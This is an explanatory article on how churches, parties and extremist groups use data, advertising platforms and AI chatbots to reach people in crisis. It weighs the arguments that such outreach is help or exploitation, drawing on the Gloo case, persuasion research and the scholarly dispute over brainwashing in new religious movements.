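# AI-targeted recruitment of people in personal crisis by religious, political and extremist movements

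## Background on conversion, targeting and persuasion

In 2021 a woman whose son had died gave her contact details to a web page that offered to connect grieving people with a local church. Pages like this reach people through advertisements on Facebook and next to Google searches such as "how to deal with grief". Gloo, the company behind the page, passed her details to Concord Church, a Baptist congregation in Dallas. Margo McClinton Stoglin, who worked with the church, called the woman, prayed with her and told her how to sign up with the congregation and a nonprofit that offers counselling, according to Fox Business' *Churches look for new members, with help from personal online data*.

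Belief communities, meaning groups whose members share convictions and a practice, have long found newcomers among people whose lives have recently been disrupted. Sociologists call such a moment a turning point, when old commitments end or fail through a death, a divorce, a lost job or a move to a strange city. In the past, a church, party or extremist cell had to hear about such an event from someone. Now search terms and commercial data can identify the people affected, and AI systems can talk with thousands of them individually at little cost.

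### From stranger to member

Recruitment of this kind has five steps: finding a person, reaching them, changing their mind, forming a personal tie with them, and keeping them in the movement. The order varies, and many people make friends in a group long before they believe any of its teachings. AI is much better suited to some steps than to others.

People in crisis sometimes find a movement themselves, through a search such as "how to deal with grief", which reveals their need without any prediction. Otherwise, a movement can use a predictive model. The model starts from people whose situation is already known, such as couples who have divorced, learns which patterns in ordinary records like card spending or travel bookings went along with the divorce, and scores everybody else for the same patterns. A movement can also ask an advertising platform for a lookalike audience, a set of people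 whose data resemble those of a known group. New America's *God's Conversion Rate* (2019) described churches that use their membership lists in this way to advertise to strangers who resemble their members. A divorce model and a lookalike audience may well pick out different people, since the model is built to detect a crisis, while the churches' audiences are matched to existing members. The article makes a similar point, calling lookalikes "not exactly a lost sheep strategy", after the parable of the shepherd who leaves ninety-nine sheep to search for the one that strayed.

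An advertiser sets a budget and a goal, such as clicks, and the platform's software decides who in the permitted audience sees the advertisement, learning from who responds. The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025 according to the European Commission, calls these methods "ad-delivery techniques" and defines them separately from targeting. The distinction matters for people in crisis because a church that buys an advertisement about grief and asks for clicks will probably reach grieving people, even if nobody at the church selected them. Advertisers can also choose where and when an advertisement appears. One church communicator told New America about aiming advertisements at an elementary school between three and four in the afternoon, when parents sit in a line of cars looking at their phones. In the preamble to the regulation,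 EU legislators express concern about political advertisements timed for moments when a person is sensitive to a certain kind of message.

A language model can try to change minds by writing a different appeal to each reader or by holding a conversation. Conversation seems to be more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI systems argue for political positions with adults in the UK. In two comparisons, talking with the AI shifted opinions 41% and 52% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

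A personal tie, or affective bond, is liking or trust between a possible recruit and a member. In the church cases that reporters have described, humans still form this tie. Staff at City on a Hill, a Southern Baptist church in the Dallas area, talk one to one with people who arrive through online searches and sometimes offer them a ride. One woman who had lost a relative to Covid-19 joined the grief group first and came to a service the following Sunday, a pastor there said. Chatbots are available at any hour and don't lose patience, and some people already confide in them. Christian Today's *Young people are turning to AI more than pastors* reported in July 2026 that a growing number of Christians in their twenties and thirties take spiritual struggles to AI before they take them to a pastor or elder. It is an open question whether liking a chatbot leads someone to like a movement's members.

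Retaining members is also a prediction problem. Tal Frankfurt, whose consulting firm works with faith-based groups, told reporters that churches want to predict a person's capacity to give and their likelihood of dropping out of a programme, as a bank would. In *How much privacy should you expect at church?*, Pidcock (2026) expressed alarm at what he sees as an effort by leaders of Lakepointe Church in Rockwall, Texas, to build a system in which AI could monitor the movements of staff, members and visitors. Whatever its purpose, such a system could also show who had stopped coming.

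### Who gets the message, and what it says

Targeting means using data about people to choose who receives a message. Personalisation means changing the message to suit the recipient. A church that shows the same advertisement only to recent widows is targeting. A political party that writes to every household in a town and has a language model adjust each letter is personalising. Many campaigns combine the two. For example, the Seventh-day Adventist Church chose the audience and wording together when it drafted a Facebook advertisement for hospital patients that reads "Sometimes life doesn't make sense. We're here to pray for you".

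Definitions of targeting differ on whether it means selecting an audience, wording a message, or both. Niederdeppe, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment*, use "targeting" for writing with a subgroup in mind and "tailoring" for fitting a message to individuals, so both terms concern wording. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) adopts a definition that combines selection and wording: "creating finely honed messages targeted at narrow categories of voters". The EU definition covers only selection, meaning techniques that address an advertisement only to particular people, or exclude them, on the basis of personal data.

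Evidence on personalising a message does not carry over to targeting, which means choosing whom to approach. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the AI information about the person it was talking to added 0.43 percentage points of persuasion, while a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced a shift of about eight points. The information was demographic and political, such as age and party, and did not cover a death or an illness in the family. Other results are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts large studies that found little added value from personalisation with one in which GPT-4, given demographic facts about its opponents, outperformed human debaters. Even if personalisation adds nothing, targeting could still work, because people differ in how open they are to an offer. The 2025 experiments did not test this. They measured the effect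 of giving a model more information about each participant, and did not seek out people in a receptive state.

### A changed opinion is not a member

Conversion is a change of conviction and allegiance. The sociologist James T. Richardson, in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Conversion*, writes that scholars of religion use the word mainly for beliefs and feelings, while people who study social movements prefer "recruitment", which refers to taking part. Marketers use "convert" far more loosely. Jason Ake, whose firm has helped churches with their targeting, counts a person as converted once they give an email address or phone number.

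Any claim of success therefore has to be checked against what was counted. Christianity Today reported in 2020 that three of the largest online ministries accounted for at least 200 million "gospel presentations" a year, and that clicks on one ministry's search advertisements about finding hope rose 170% in the second half of March, as the pandemic took hold. These figures measure views and clicks, and don't show how many of those people ever went to a church.

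Experiments on AI persuasion have measured changes in opinion and one-off donations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI moved the ratings further than elite competitive debaters did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. A donation is better evidence than a rating because it costs the donor money, but it takes only a minute and need not lead to further contact with the charity. Membership of a movement involves many acts over a long period, usually with other people, and neither experiment measured it. Warmth towards the persuader is also a poor proxy for membership. *Sensed but Not Told* describes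 studies of charity appeals in which changing an AI's emotional language or personality altered people's trust and empathy without consistently altering how much they gave.

People can also join without believing, or without knowing what they have joined. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984) reviews the sociologist Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church, the movement of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. Of the church's American members, 18% admitted that they had found out it was Moon's only after joining.

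### Why the base rate matters

A base rate is how common something is in the whole population before any selection. The base rate for joining a demanding group is very low, which can make claims about effectiveness misleading. Suppose a hypothetical movement shows an advertisement to 100,000 people.

| Stage | People | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| See the advertisement | 100,000 | |
| Click on it | 1,000 | 1% |
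| Leave a phone number | 100 | 10% |
| Talk with the member who calls | 50 | 50% |
| Come to a meeting | 20 | 40% |
| Still belong a year later | 4 | 20% |

Suppose the movement instead buys a targeted audience of the same size, 100,000 people, who are three times as likely to join. It gains twelve members instead of four, and the other 99,988 people still don't join. A seller would be right that the technique triples recruitment, and a sceptic would also be right that it is wrong about nearly everyone it selects.

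The shares in the table multiply, so tripling any one of them would also give twelve if the others stayed the same. They might not, because a cleverer advertisement can attract people who are only curious, who click and even leave a number but never come to a meeting. Lower shares at the later stages then offset the gain.

Published figures tend to start late in this funnel. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, recalled her finding that 90% of people who attended a Unification workshop did not join, and that most of those who did join left within two years. In Sexton's account of the same research, 4% were full-time members two years on. These people had already volunteered for a two-day workshop, so they correspond roughly to the twenty at the meeting in the invented example, and 4% of twenty is less than one person. Still, 4% is a fairly high rate for a request that strangers hand over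 their working lives, though it would be disappointing in sales.

A small yield can still have serious consequences. A violent group may need only one recruit. In the example, the movement still has the phone numbers of 96 people who did not stay, some of whom may have shared them in the worst month of their lives.

### What joining asks of a person

An ordinary congregation asks a newcomer to attend, and perhaps to accept baptism and give money, and lets them leave easily. Other religious groups ask for much more. Barker distinguishes movements such as the Unification Church and the Hare Krishnas, which tend to expect members to live communally and work full time, from self-development movements such as Transcendental Meditation, whose participants are more like clients. She warns that many groups have features of both. Sexton describes full-time Unification members spending their days recruiting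 and selling peanuts, candles and flowers to raise funds.

A political party generally asks for less. It wants a vote, which nobody can check, and it asks keen supporters to pay a subscription and spend some evenings canvassing. The EU regulation reflects this in its definition of political advertising, which depends partly on the aim of influencing elections, voting behaviour or legislation and does not mention joining a party. Changing someone's opinion can therefore achieve most of what a party wants, so the persuasion experiments are fairly directly relevant to its work. They are much less directly relevant to a group that wants a recruit to move in.

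Extremist movements, some of which are also religious or political in the ordinary sense, may ask for secrecy, a break with family, the risk of prison and eventually violence. Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to accept or support political violence, and someone can go through it and act alone without ever joining an organisation. Counting members can therefore make an extremist group's propaganda look less dangerous than it is. This is the opposite of the error in counting clicks on a church's advertising, which makes the advertising look more successful than it is.

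### Three views of the practice

Scholars disagreed about how people came to join the new religions of the 1960s and 1970s. In one account, which Richardson calls the "brainwashing" perspective, leaders used powerful psychological techniques on young people who were more or less helpless against them. In the other, recruits weighed the alternatives, sometimes quite systematically, and negotiated over what they would have to do and believe. Barker concluded from her workshop figures that mind control could not adequately explain who joined.

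Data and AI have reopened the dispute, which now has three sides. Defenders of the practice say that finding people in pain and offering them company and prayer helps them. Critics say it exploits people who cannot properly weigh the offer at that moment, which makes it manipulation by at least some definitions. Sceptics say that people join through friends, so targeting adds little. They draw on research that goes back to John Lofland and Rodney Stark's 1965 model of conversion.

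Defenders and critics of targeted recruitment disagree about whether someone in crisis can still judge what a movement is offering. Both assume that a crisis makes people more likely to join and that data can show who is in one, but sceptics doubt these assumptions. All three groups would have to reconsider their views if a chatbot could fill the role of a friend in recruitment.

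## The view that reaching people in crisis is a form of help

People in pain often want help, and many congregations offer it free, through a grief group, a counsellor or someone to pray with. Churches that use data to find such people say they are making sure the offer reaches them. Randy Frazee, the lead pastor of Westside Family Church near Kansas City, told The Wall Street Journal in 2021 that many people were "in pain and isolated" and said, "If you don't come to church, the church will come to you." Fox Business republished the Journal's report.

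Defenders also argue that waiting for people to walk in no longer works. MinistryWatch's *Gloo Mines Big Data to Connect Seekers with Churches* quotes Heather Cirmo, a spokesperson for Gloo, the company that introduced the grieving mother to Concord Church. She says that people now look online for answers about relationships, money and health, and are less likely to ask a church. If she is right, a church that stays offline leaves people in crisis to rely on whatever the search engine returns. Jesus Film Project's *How AI and Evangelism Work Together to Reach Every Nation* makes the starker claim that people are already searching and will find either truth or confusion.

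Commercial advertisers already reach people in crisis. Gloo's co-founder Scott Beck gave the example of someone who searches for "divorce" and sees an advertisement for a divorce lawyer. Christian Ethics Today's *‘He Gets Us’ is feeding information to data analysts* quotes his alternative, an advertisement headed "Restore Your Marriage" that invites the person to connect with a church. If a lawyer may use a failing marriage to find a client, it is hard to see why only the church should hold back. Gloo calls it a "moral imperative" to give churches and recovery centres the data and technology that big corporations have.

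The comparison with the lawyer's advertisement shows that churches are doing nothing unusual, but that doesn't make the practice good, and someone who dislikes the lawyer's advertisement can object to both. The church's advertisement also isn't always the kinder one. A woman leaving a violent husband may need the lawyer urgently, and her search term looks the same as that of a woman who hopes to reconcile.

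Churches also have a religious reason to reach out, since evangelists take their mandate from Jesus's instruction to "make disciples of all nations" (Huizinga, 2025, *The Use of AI in Proclamation Evangelism*). For a church that believes this, the invitation is probably the most valuable part of the help, and leaving it out would be unkind. Such churches therefore tend to combine help with recruitment. Margo McClinton Stoglin, who phoned the grieving mother, said of people who sign up at Concord, "we help them become members, we help them become baptized". Other churches describe wider aims. Frazee said Westside also wanted to serve people in the community, and Sam Neves, an official of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, said one goal of its advertising was to avert suicides by offering free pastoral care online. A church's claim to be helping is most convincing when people who never join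 still get the counselling or the grief group.

### Gloo's predictions and introductions

Scott and Theresa Beck started Gloo in Boulder, Colorado, in 2010. Scott Beck had been an investor and executive at Blockbuster Video and Boston Market. By 2021 the company had about 200 workers, and its marketing documents described profiles of about 245 million people in the United States. More than 30,000 churches had signed up, about 10% of the country's total by Gloo's estimate. Some used a free version, and the average premium customer paid $1,500 a year.

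Gloo sold churches predictions about the people living around them. It combined thousands of data points from outside suppliers with data it collected through churches, and claimed in its marketing materials that it could predict the characteristics of people who might have a troubled marriage, depression, anxiety or a propensity for drug addiction. For its divorce model, Gloo started with a list of 30,000 divorced couples and identified more than 33 million married Americans with similar patterns. That count alone doesn't show how many of them would divorce.

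Westside received one of these reports in September 2021. It predicted that 25% of marriages within five miles might be on the verge of divorce, that 26% of people were likely to experience an opioid addiction, and that 3% of households had someone who was depressed or anxious. Gloo said it did not give churches names or exact locations from its suppliers' data. A pastor could use the report to decide whether to start a marriage course, but not to identify which households needed one. An article in Christianity Today promoting Gloo's data cites Nehemiah as a biblical precedent for this kind of planning, because he gathered information about the community before he rebuilt the wall of Jerusalem.

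Gloo also introduced churches to individuals, through the web pages and search advertisements already described. Popular search terms cost more than one church could afford, so Gloo had churches pool their money. In some cities donors instead paid the annual fee, which Christianity Today puts at $1,000 to $1,700 per church. When someone left their details, Gloo chose a church based on its distance, capacity and programmes. City on a Hill, a church near Dallas, met more than a dozen people this way after they searched for terms related to marital distress, anxiety or grief. Chris Cunnington, a pastor there, described them as "people who are already moving in this direction".

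These cases are much better evidence for connecting churches with people in crisis than for predicting who is in crisis. The woman at Concord had filled in a form, and the people at City on a Hill had typed their troubles into Google. Neither church needed a profile of 245 million Americans to meet them. The cases are also few, and churches chose which ones to tell. They record that contact took place, but not whether anyone's grief eased or marriage recovered.

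Gloo came under pressure over its predictions. It initially said its basic consumer file came from Wunderman Thompson, owned by the advertising group WPP. While the Journal was reporting the story, Wunderman ended the contract without giving a reason and asked Gloo to delete its data. Gloo said Wunderman had left because the partnership had become public. Wunderman said its data held nothing about addiction, and Gloo, citing confidential agreements, would not say where it had learned who struggled with addiction or mental illness. Beck later said Gloo had recently stopped using data on addiction and mental illness.

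Gloo had told the Journal in a written statement, "We believe this is the right thing to do." Dropping the mental health data doesn't refute that, since a company can believe in a practice and still find it too damaging to defend. But it does mean the case for help now depends more on people who come forward themselves.

### He Gets Us and the people who replied

Gloo's best-known work of this kind was for He Gets Us, a $100 million advertising campaign about a relatable Jesus. *Want New Visitors at Church This Month?*, a paid article for Gloo in Christianity Today, reports that people had viewed the campaign's videos over 474 million times and that over 123,000 people had asked for more information, or about one request for every 3,900 views. Gloo passed each enquirer, whom it called an "Explorer", to one of nearly 23,000 churches, where a pastor or volunteer replied by text message. The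 company said it made over 400 introductions a day across all its advertising.

Devon Kline, who led this work at Gloo, contrasted it with door-to-door evangelism, in which the church goes to people uninvited. "Those who are responding to digital content are coming toward the church," she said. This is a good answer to the charge of intrusion when someone has filled in a form, but it doesn't cover the earlier step, in which the church pays to show a lonely person an advertisement. Kline said the best-performing advertisements addressed a "felt need" such as loneliness or money trouble, although Neves reported that general advertisements drew more responses at his own church.

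Someone who consents to a first contact has also not necessarily agreed to what happens to the conversation afterwards. In 2024 the Christian writer Keith Giles reported that a pastor in El Paso had disclosed a woman's private text messages in a sermon, identifying her to the congregation and to anyone who listened online. The pastor apologised and the recording was taken down. In a follow-up on Patheos, *THEY EXPLOIT US*, Giles connected the case with the Explorer programme and looked into who could join it. According to Giles, customers needed only $49, a name, an address and a credit card number, and Gloo did not ask them to show that they were clergy or represented a church.

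He Gets Us replied that it had never sold data to Gloo. It said Gloo had been a service provider that used postcodes people entered themselves to match willing enquirers with nearby help. A nonprofit called Come Near had taken over the campaign in November 2023, and by February 2024 it had removed the chat function and the Gloo connections from the website. A spokesman called the woman's experience "regrettable" and asked Giles to pass on an apology for any part the campaign had played.

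Giles also accused Gloo of breaking its own privacy policy, which said it did not share identifiable information from data suppliers. He seems to be mistaken, because explorers supply their own details and ask for contact, and a different clause covered them. His complaint about vetting is much stronger. Someone who asks to hear from a church has reason to expect that whoever contacts them has been vetted, and is unlikely to expect to be mentioned in a sermon.

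The acceptable use policy on Gloo's website, last revised in December 2022, bars customers from sharing health data or other sensitive information through the service, sharing another person's information there without permission, or trying to identify people in anonymous data. It also bars them from using the service to promote a party or candidate. The ban on sharing information through Gloo's services probably would not cover sharing it in a sermon.

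However, the policy also bars marketing based on Gloo's data from mentioning how the sender selected the recipients or where their information came from. There is a humane reason for this, since few people would want a letter saying that software had predicted their marriage was failing. But recipients then can't tell from the message that it was based on a prediction, so they can't object to the prediction or correct it.

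Other Christians had raised such worries earlier. Christianity Today (2019) reported on an evangelical statement about AI that condemned "manipulative and coercive" data collection and denied that the use of AI is morally neutral. An article in Baptist News Global asked what Gloo does with personal data and who has access to it. The same questions have since come up about people already in a church. Unnamed insiders said the surveillance that Pidcock criticised at Lakepointe Church in Texas involved more than 400 AI tracking cameras on one campus. The pastor, Josh Howerton, answered that people could not complain both that churches let predators go unnoticed and that churches have extensive security. That is a fair defence of cameras in children's areas, but it does not explain the cameras that the insiders said were also in staff offices.

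### Gloo as an AI company

Gloo is now a much bigger business. It listed on the Nasdaq in November 2025 and raised $73 million at $8 a share, below its target range, according to Renaissance Capital's *Christian tech platform Gloo Holdings prices IPO at $8, below the range* (2025). Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, is its executive chair. Albertson (2026) reported in *Faith Tech* that Gloo's latest quarterly revenue was up 238% on a year earlier and that it expected $195 million for 2026. It was still losing money, and Lykins (2026) reported in *Church-focused tech company holds stock sale amid losses* that it sold another 7 million shares in July 2026 for $22.75 million, or $3.25 a share, well under half the IPO price.

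Quartr's *Gloo (GLOO) Registration filing summary* (2026) reports that Gloo serves over 140,000 churches. Gloo has bought several companies since 2021, so this figure and the earlier 30,000 may not be based on the same kind of customer.

In January 2025 Gloo bought Faith Assistant, a chatbot that answers visitors to a ministry's website and connects them with staff or volunteers (WORLD, *Christian tech company purchases ministry-focused AI chatbot*). Gloo's draft prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists a similar product, Ministry Chat, which answers congregants' questions from their church's own material. Gloo tells investors it wants to modernise religious organisations' technology and help them reach audiences and donors.

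### Chatbots for enquirers

Ministries that talk with strangers online had a staffing problem long before chatbots. Global Media Outreach, which began inside the student ministry Campus Crusade for Christ in 2004, relied on volunteers, many of them retirees or Christian college students. Most volunteers are asleep at 2 a.m., when seekers will tell you anything, according to its marketing chief, Michelle Diedrich, in Christianity Today's *Do Digital Decisions Disciple?*

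The ministry, now called ExploreGod, introduced a chatbot named Gabe in 2025 that directs each enquirer to reading material or to a volunteer. It also announced an AI tool that finds material for volunteers during a conversation, a search that used to take minutes or even hours. ExploreGod's *Framing AI Based Technologies at Global Media Outreach* requires clear disclosure of AI-generated content and says that technology should add to human contact and never replace it.

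Leading The Way, the broadcasting ministry of the preacher Michael Youssef, follows the same pattern. Its MY Faith Assistant uses his teaching to answer questions and can refer users who ask for prayer or personal encouragement to the ministry's staff. The tool held more than 2,400 conversations in testing before its launch in August 2025, according to NRBTV (2025).

The argument that silence leaves people alone applies most literally where there is nobody nearby to refer an enquirer to. Transform Iran, which serves Iranians at home and abroad, built an AI tool called Kairos that draws on a large Christian library, including 7,000 of the group's own articles in Persian. Human moderators check its theology. Nigel Sussex, the group's UK development director, says in Christianity Daily's *Christian Ministry Develops AI Tool to Make the Gospel More Accessible* that it serves people for whom distance,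 persecution or the lack of a Christian community makes human contact difficult. The technologist Wes Woodell described a related plan for remote places to Ross (2026) in *Is AI going to kill us?*. Missions already send out solar-powered players with recordings of the Bible, and he is building a version that answers questions from a closed set of resources.

Anonymity is a large part of the appeal of online outreach. Heinz Oldewage works for Christian Vision, a mission organisation active in places with very few evangelical Christians. He told Laryea in *AI and the Gospel* (November 2026) that people there can ask questions online that they would never ask in public. He sees the same openness in the West, especially when people feel safe or anonymous, though he thinks online misconceptions about the church often get in the way. Oldewage wants Christians to use AI but worries about the pace.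 He says a tool that reaches someone who would never enter a church can also "counterfeit spiritual authority" and damage the people it was meant to reach.

There is certainly demand for religious chatbots. The Tuman monastery in Serbia released one that drew over 800,000 interactions in 24 hours and crashed its servers, according to BIRN, a Balkan news organisation. Much of that was surely curiosity. The University of Zurich's *Religiöse Chatbots boomen* has better evidence of need. It quotes a co-founder of the app Bible Chat, who says users bring psychological, emotional, financial and work problems. People take these problems to secular chatbots too. Evangelicals Now's *Woman finds faith through Chat-GPT* describes a young woman in a "difficult patch" who asked ChatGPT what various religions taught about assurance and later became a Christian. An evangelical student organisation supplied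 the story, and we can't tell from one case what would have happened without the chatbot. Still, the story fits the argument in Christianity Today's sponsored article *AI and the Church* that seekers will ask a machine anyway and should have one that Christians built.

Most American congregations do not use generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026) reports the results of a national survey of more than 7,400 congregational leaders in autumn 2025. About two in three of the roughly 6,000 who answered a question about how often their congregation used generative AI said not at all.

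| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Congregations with 50 or fewer at weekend worship | 79% use no generative AI |
| Congregations with more than 250 | 24% use none |
| Leaders under 60 | 41% to 45% have adopted it |
| Leaders aged 60 and over | 27% have adopted it |

For most of the non-users, the subject had never come up. Those who explained why they stayed away cited environmental and ethical concerns far more often than theological ones. The heaviest users mentioned newsletters, graphics, minutes and translation, and they were also the most likely to rule out some uses, often sermons. These answers suggest that evangelistic chatbots are mainly the work of specialist ministries and their suppliers. However, the survey would miss the software that delivers advertisements, which is a common kind of AI. In Movieguide's *Can AI Be Used to Honor God?*, a strategist at Cru (formerly Campus Crusade)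 describes using such software to find more people.

### Treating people as leads

Some of the language around these tools comes from sales. VisitorReach, which sells churches an AI assistant for text messages, cites research on "online sales leads". Outreach Magazine's *4 Ways to Effectively Use AI in Ministry* recommends AI for finding people who are "the most reachable and ripest for harvest". Harvest is a metaphor from the gospels, so a Christian reader may hear nothing commercial in it. The language in Gloo's prospectus is more clearly commercial, offering to manage donors from "acquisition" to "long-term giving". Kline advised churches to attend to a visitor's present needs, "not what they might contribute in the future". Gloo's offer and Kline's advice can both be sincere, because Gloo's fundraising customers and its Explorers are largely different people, but a church that uses Gloo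 for both fundraising and outreach has to keep the two separate.

The older form of the complaint is that online evangelists count decisions and lose sight of people. In 2014 Global Media Outreach reported more than 30 million online decisions for Jesus, while an average visit to one of its sites lasted about seven minutes. Richard Peace, a professor of evangelism at Fuller Theological Seminary, asked whether that was long enough for such a momentous choice. Mary Schaller, who ran a network of local Bible studies, worried that clicking a button could give people a false expectation of salvation. Diedrich replied that a click is no different from raising a hand in church. She added that even if only 2% of the ministry's 135 million decisions since 2004 had lasted, she knew of nothing as effective. That would be 2.7 million people, but the 2% was an illustration. Historically, only 5 to 10%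 of those who clicked went on to any further activity with the ministry's help, such as talking with a mentor or finding a church.

The loss of contact matters more to the claim of helping than the inflated count does. Of the 7.5 million people who viewed the Billy Graham Evangelistic Association's presentation online in 2014, fewer than 230,000, or about 3%, left contact details. The rest may have found comfort in what they read, but no one could bring them a meal or sit with them. Diedrich acknowledged this difficulty, noting that people go to the internet partly because it is anonymous. Anonymity lets them speak freely, but it also prevents a congregation from giving them company, which is the main thing it has to offer.

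Ministries differ on how much of a conversation with a seeker AI should handle. In its account of its technology, ExploreGod promises every seeker a "human-to-human experience", while its platform also tracks their "spiritual progress". *Artificial Intelligence in Evangelism and Faith*, by the online ministry Need Him Global, takes a stricter line. It criticises faith-based groups whose chatbots are designed to generate "salvations", and says that cornering visitors into a decision often leaves them more confused. The ministry's staff, board members and volunteers must affirm each year a policy that AI will never replace a live conversation with a seeker. They do use AI to review those conversations afterwards and to simulate seekers when they train new volunteers.

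## The view that it exploits people who cannot weigh the offer

Critics of crisis outreach doubt that a grieving or lonely person can consider an offer of help and turn it down, as its defenders assume. Much of the critics' thinking goes back to how the Unification Church recruited in California in the late 1970s, which the Supreme Court of California's *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988) describes in detail.

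David Molko was 27, had recently passed the Pennsylvania bar examination and was unsure what to do next. In January 1979 two strangers at a San Francisco bus stop invited him to dinner. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. After dinner the group showed him slides of its farm at Boonville, a few hours north, and said a van was leaving in a few minutes. At the farm, exercise, lectures and discussions filled the day, and a member went with him even to the bathroom. When he asked to go back to the city, his hosts said he was free to take a bus at three in the morning and urged him to stay. On the twelfth day a member told him the group was part of the Unification Church. He was angry, but he stayed, gave the church $6,000 and became a member. He left after "deprogrammers" hired by his parents abducted him and spent three days talking him out of his new beliefs.

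Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student who was changing buses in the city, told her recruiters that she did not want to get involved with a religious group. They replied that their members came from different religious backgrounds. She learned the group's name 22 days later.

Both of them sued. The story comes mostly from them, and the judges had to interpret it in the plaintiffs' favour because they were deciding whether the case should go to trial. But the church conceded, for the purposes of argument, that its members had knowingly misrepresented who they were.

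### The critics' case

The psychologist Margaret Singer examined Molko and Leal and became the best-known critic of such recruitment. Michael Langone, another psychologist, has surveyed former members of many groups.

Critics argue that someone who badly wants relief thinks about whether an offer will bring it and less about what they might have to give up. *The Prey of Cults*, an article from the New England Skeptical Society, reproduces Langone's list of what makes people vulnerable, which begins with a high level of stress or dissatisfaction. The article also mentions people who have just lost a job, got divorced or arrived somewhere new, who have no strong ties to compete with the group's welcome.

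A recruiter who hides the movement's name withholds the fact a recruit would most want to check. Members told Molko that people who had heard bad stories about the church tended not to listen if they knew its name first, which amounts to admitting that some recruits would have refused had they known it.

The requests then grow by small steps. Molko agreed to a dinner, then a trip, then a few more days, and nobody asked him for his savings when they first met him at the bus stop. Singer thought people who change a little at a time may not notice how much they have changed. She described a young man at a lecture who took off his shoes and lowered his voice because everyone else had, and kept his questions to himself. But he declined when his hosts invited him back, and two men hurried him out by a back door. Her example suggests that going along with a group for an evening doesn't have to lead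 to further involvement.

Leaving becomes hard once a member's friends, work and hopes all depend on the movement. Members taught Molko that his parents were agents of Satan, and Leal came to believe that her family would be damned if she left. Leal sold flowers in Los Angeles from seven in the morning until midnight on 19 out of 20 days. Langone (2005) reported that the former members he surveyed had spent an average of 6.7 years in their groups.

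Data could give recruiters a further advantage. One of Leal's recruiters mentioned that she was waiting for a friend from Switzerland. When Leal said she loved to ski, the recruiter answered that the friend was a skier too. The recruiter knew about this interest only because Leal chose to mention it. A recruiter with commercial data might know about a hobby, or a death in the family, before the conversation starts. Gloo said it gave churches its predictions without names. With a prediction about a named person, a recruiter could open with sympathy that fits the person's situation, and the recruit couldn't tell whether it was a coincidence.

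Former members still describe much of this pattern. A committee of the state parliament in Victoria, Australia, received 291 submissions and 317 responses to a questionnaire. The Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026) groups the testimony under headings that include the targeting of vulnerability, front organisations, "incremental disclosure" and barriers to leaving. The testimony is good evidence that these things happen, but it is a poor guide to how often, because people with bad experiences are the most likely to come forward. Doherty (2026), in *Anti-Cultism Down Under. 1. The Victorian Inquiry Report Release Debacle*, called the committee's conclusions biased and unsubstantiated. According to the Parliament of Victoria's *Impact of high-control groups revealed* (2025), 38% of questionnaire respondents came to their group through a friend or relative,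 which does not fit well with the image of the stranger at the bus stop.

### The dispute over brainwashing

Besides accusing recruiters of deceit, Singer made the stronger claim that some groups put people through "thought reform", a programme that changes their beliefs and sense of self without their noticing. The idea came from research on Chinese political indoctrination and on prisoners of the Korean War, mainly by the psychiatrist Robert Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein.

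In Singer's version, the group keeps recruits unaware of its plans for them, controls their time and surroundings, and makes them feel powerless and dependent. It suppresses their old habits, rewards new ones, and treats any criticism as a fault in the critic. She held that none of this requires locks or violence. She didn't think it always worked or that its effects lasted, and observed that most people who leave such groups become much as they were before.

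James Richardson, the sociologist who distinguished conversion from recruitment, thought the theory explained very little. Lifton had interviewed 40 people and described 11 of them in detail, and Schein's original sample was 15 American civilians. Richardson took this research to show that captors could make prisoners comply but were generally bad at changing their convictions. It would be surprising if a church that did not hold its recruits captive did better. He also noted that the movements were small. The Unification Church probably never had more than 10,000 American members. The Family, formerly the Children of God, had about 3,000 adult members left after more than 57,000 people had joined it over 25 years. Barker's workshop figures also support Richardson's argument.

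Richardson argued that many recruits were seekers who deliberately used a new religion to change their lives, and he cited studies in which members' wellbeing had improved. He also noted that the brainwashing explanation is convenient because it lets parents blame the group, former members disown a decision they regret, and deprogrammers justify what they do. People who go through deprogramming often learn the explanation from the deprogrammer, so their later testimony is hard to use as evidence for it.

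The membership figures are strong evidence against the idea that a movement can convert almost anyone. They are weaker evidence against the claim that its methods work on a few people, which Singer could accept. But if most people attend the same lectures and leave, those who stay may differ in what they were looking for, and the lectures would then explain less of why they stayed.

Two surveys of former members help to explain why critics overrated the brainwashing theory. In the earlier one, by Conway, Siegelman and Coggins, 44% of the 426 respondents came from the Unification Church and about 70% had gone through deprogramming. In Langone's survey of about 300 people from 101 groups, 5% came from the Unification Church, 13% had gone through deprogramming, and 60% had left without any outside intervention. Langone writes that Boonville fitted the brainwashing model far better than other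 groups did, and that many parents and professionals took it to be typical. On the other side, Barker told fellow scholars of religion in 1995 that some of them had withheld unflattering facts about new movements, for fear that others would use those facts to justify deprogramming.

### The psychologists' verdict

Richardson's side has often cited the American Psychological Association, which set up a task force on the subject in the 1980s, chaired by Singer. Four reviewers read the draft *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa objected that the word "brainwashing" explains nothing, and that psychologists should admit how little they know about persuasion. Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut found that the draft claimed widespread harm without supporting data.

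In May 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association (1987) told the task force that it could not accept the report, saying that the report lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

Massimo Introvigne of CESNUR, a research centre on new religions, later told Italian audiences that the association had declared brainwashing nonexistent. Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000), in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association*, found the memo and pointed out that his accounts omitted its sentence about insufficient information. Their article appeared in a journal sympathetic to the critics, but they are right about the memo's text, in which the board rejected a report and left the question open.

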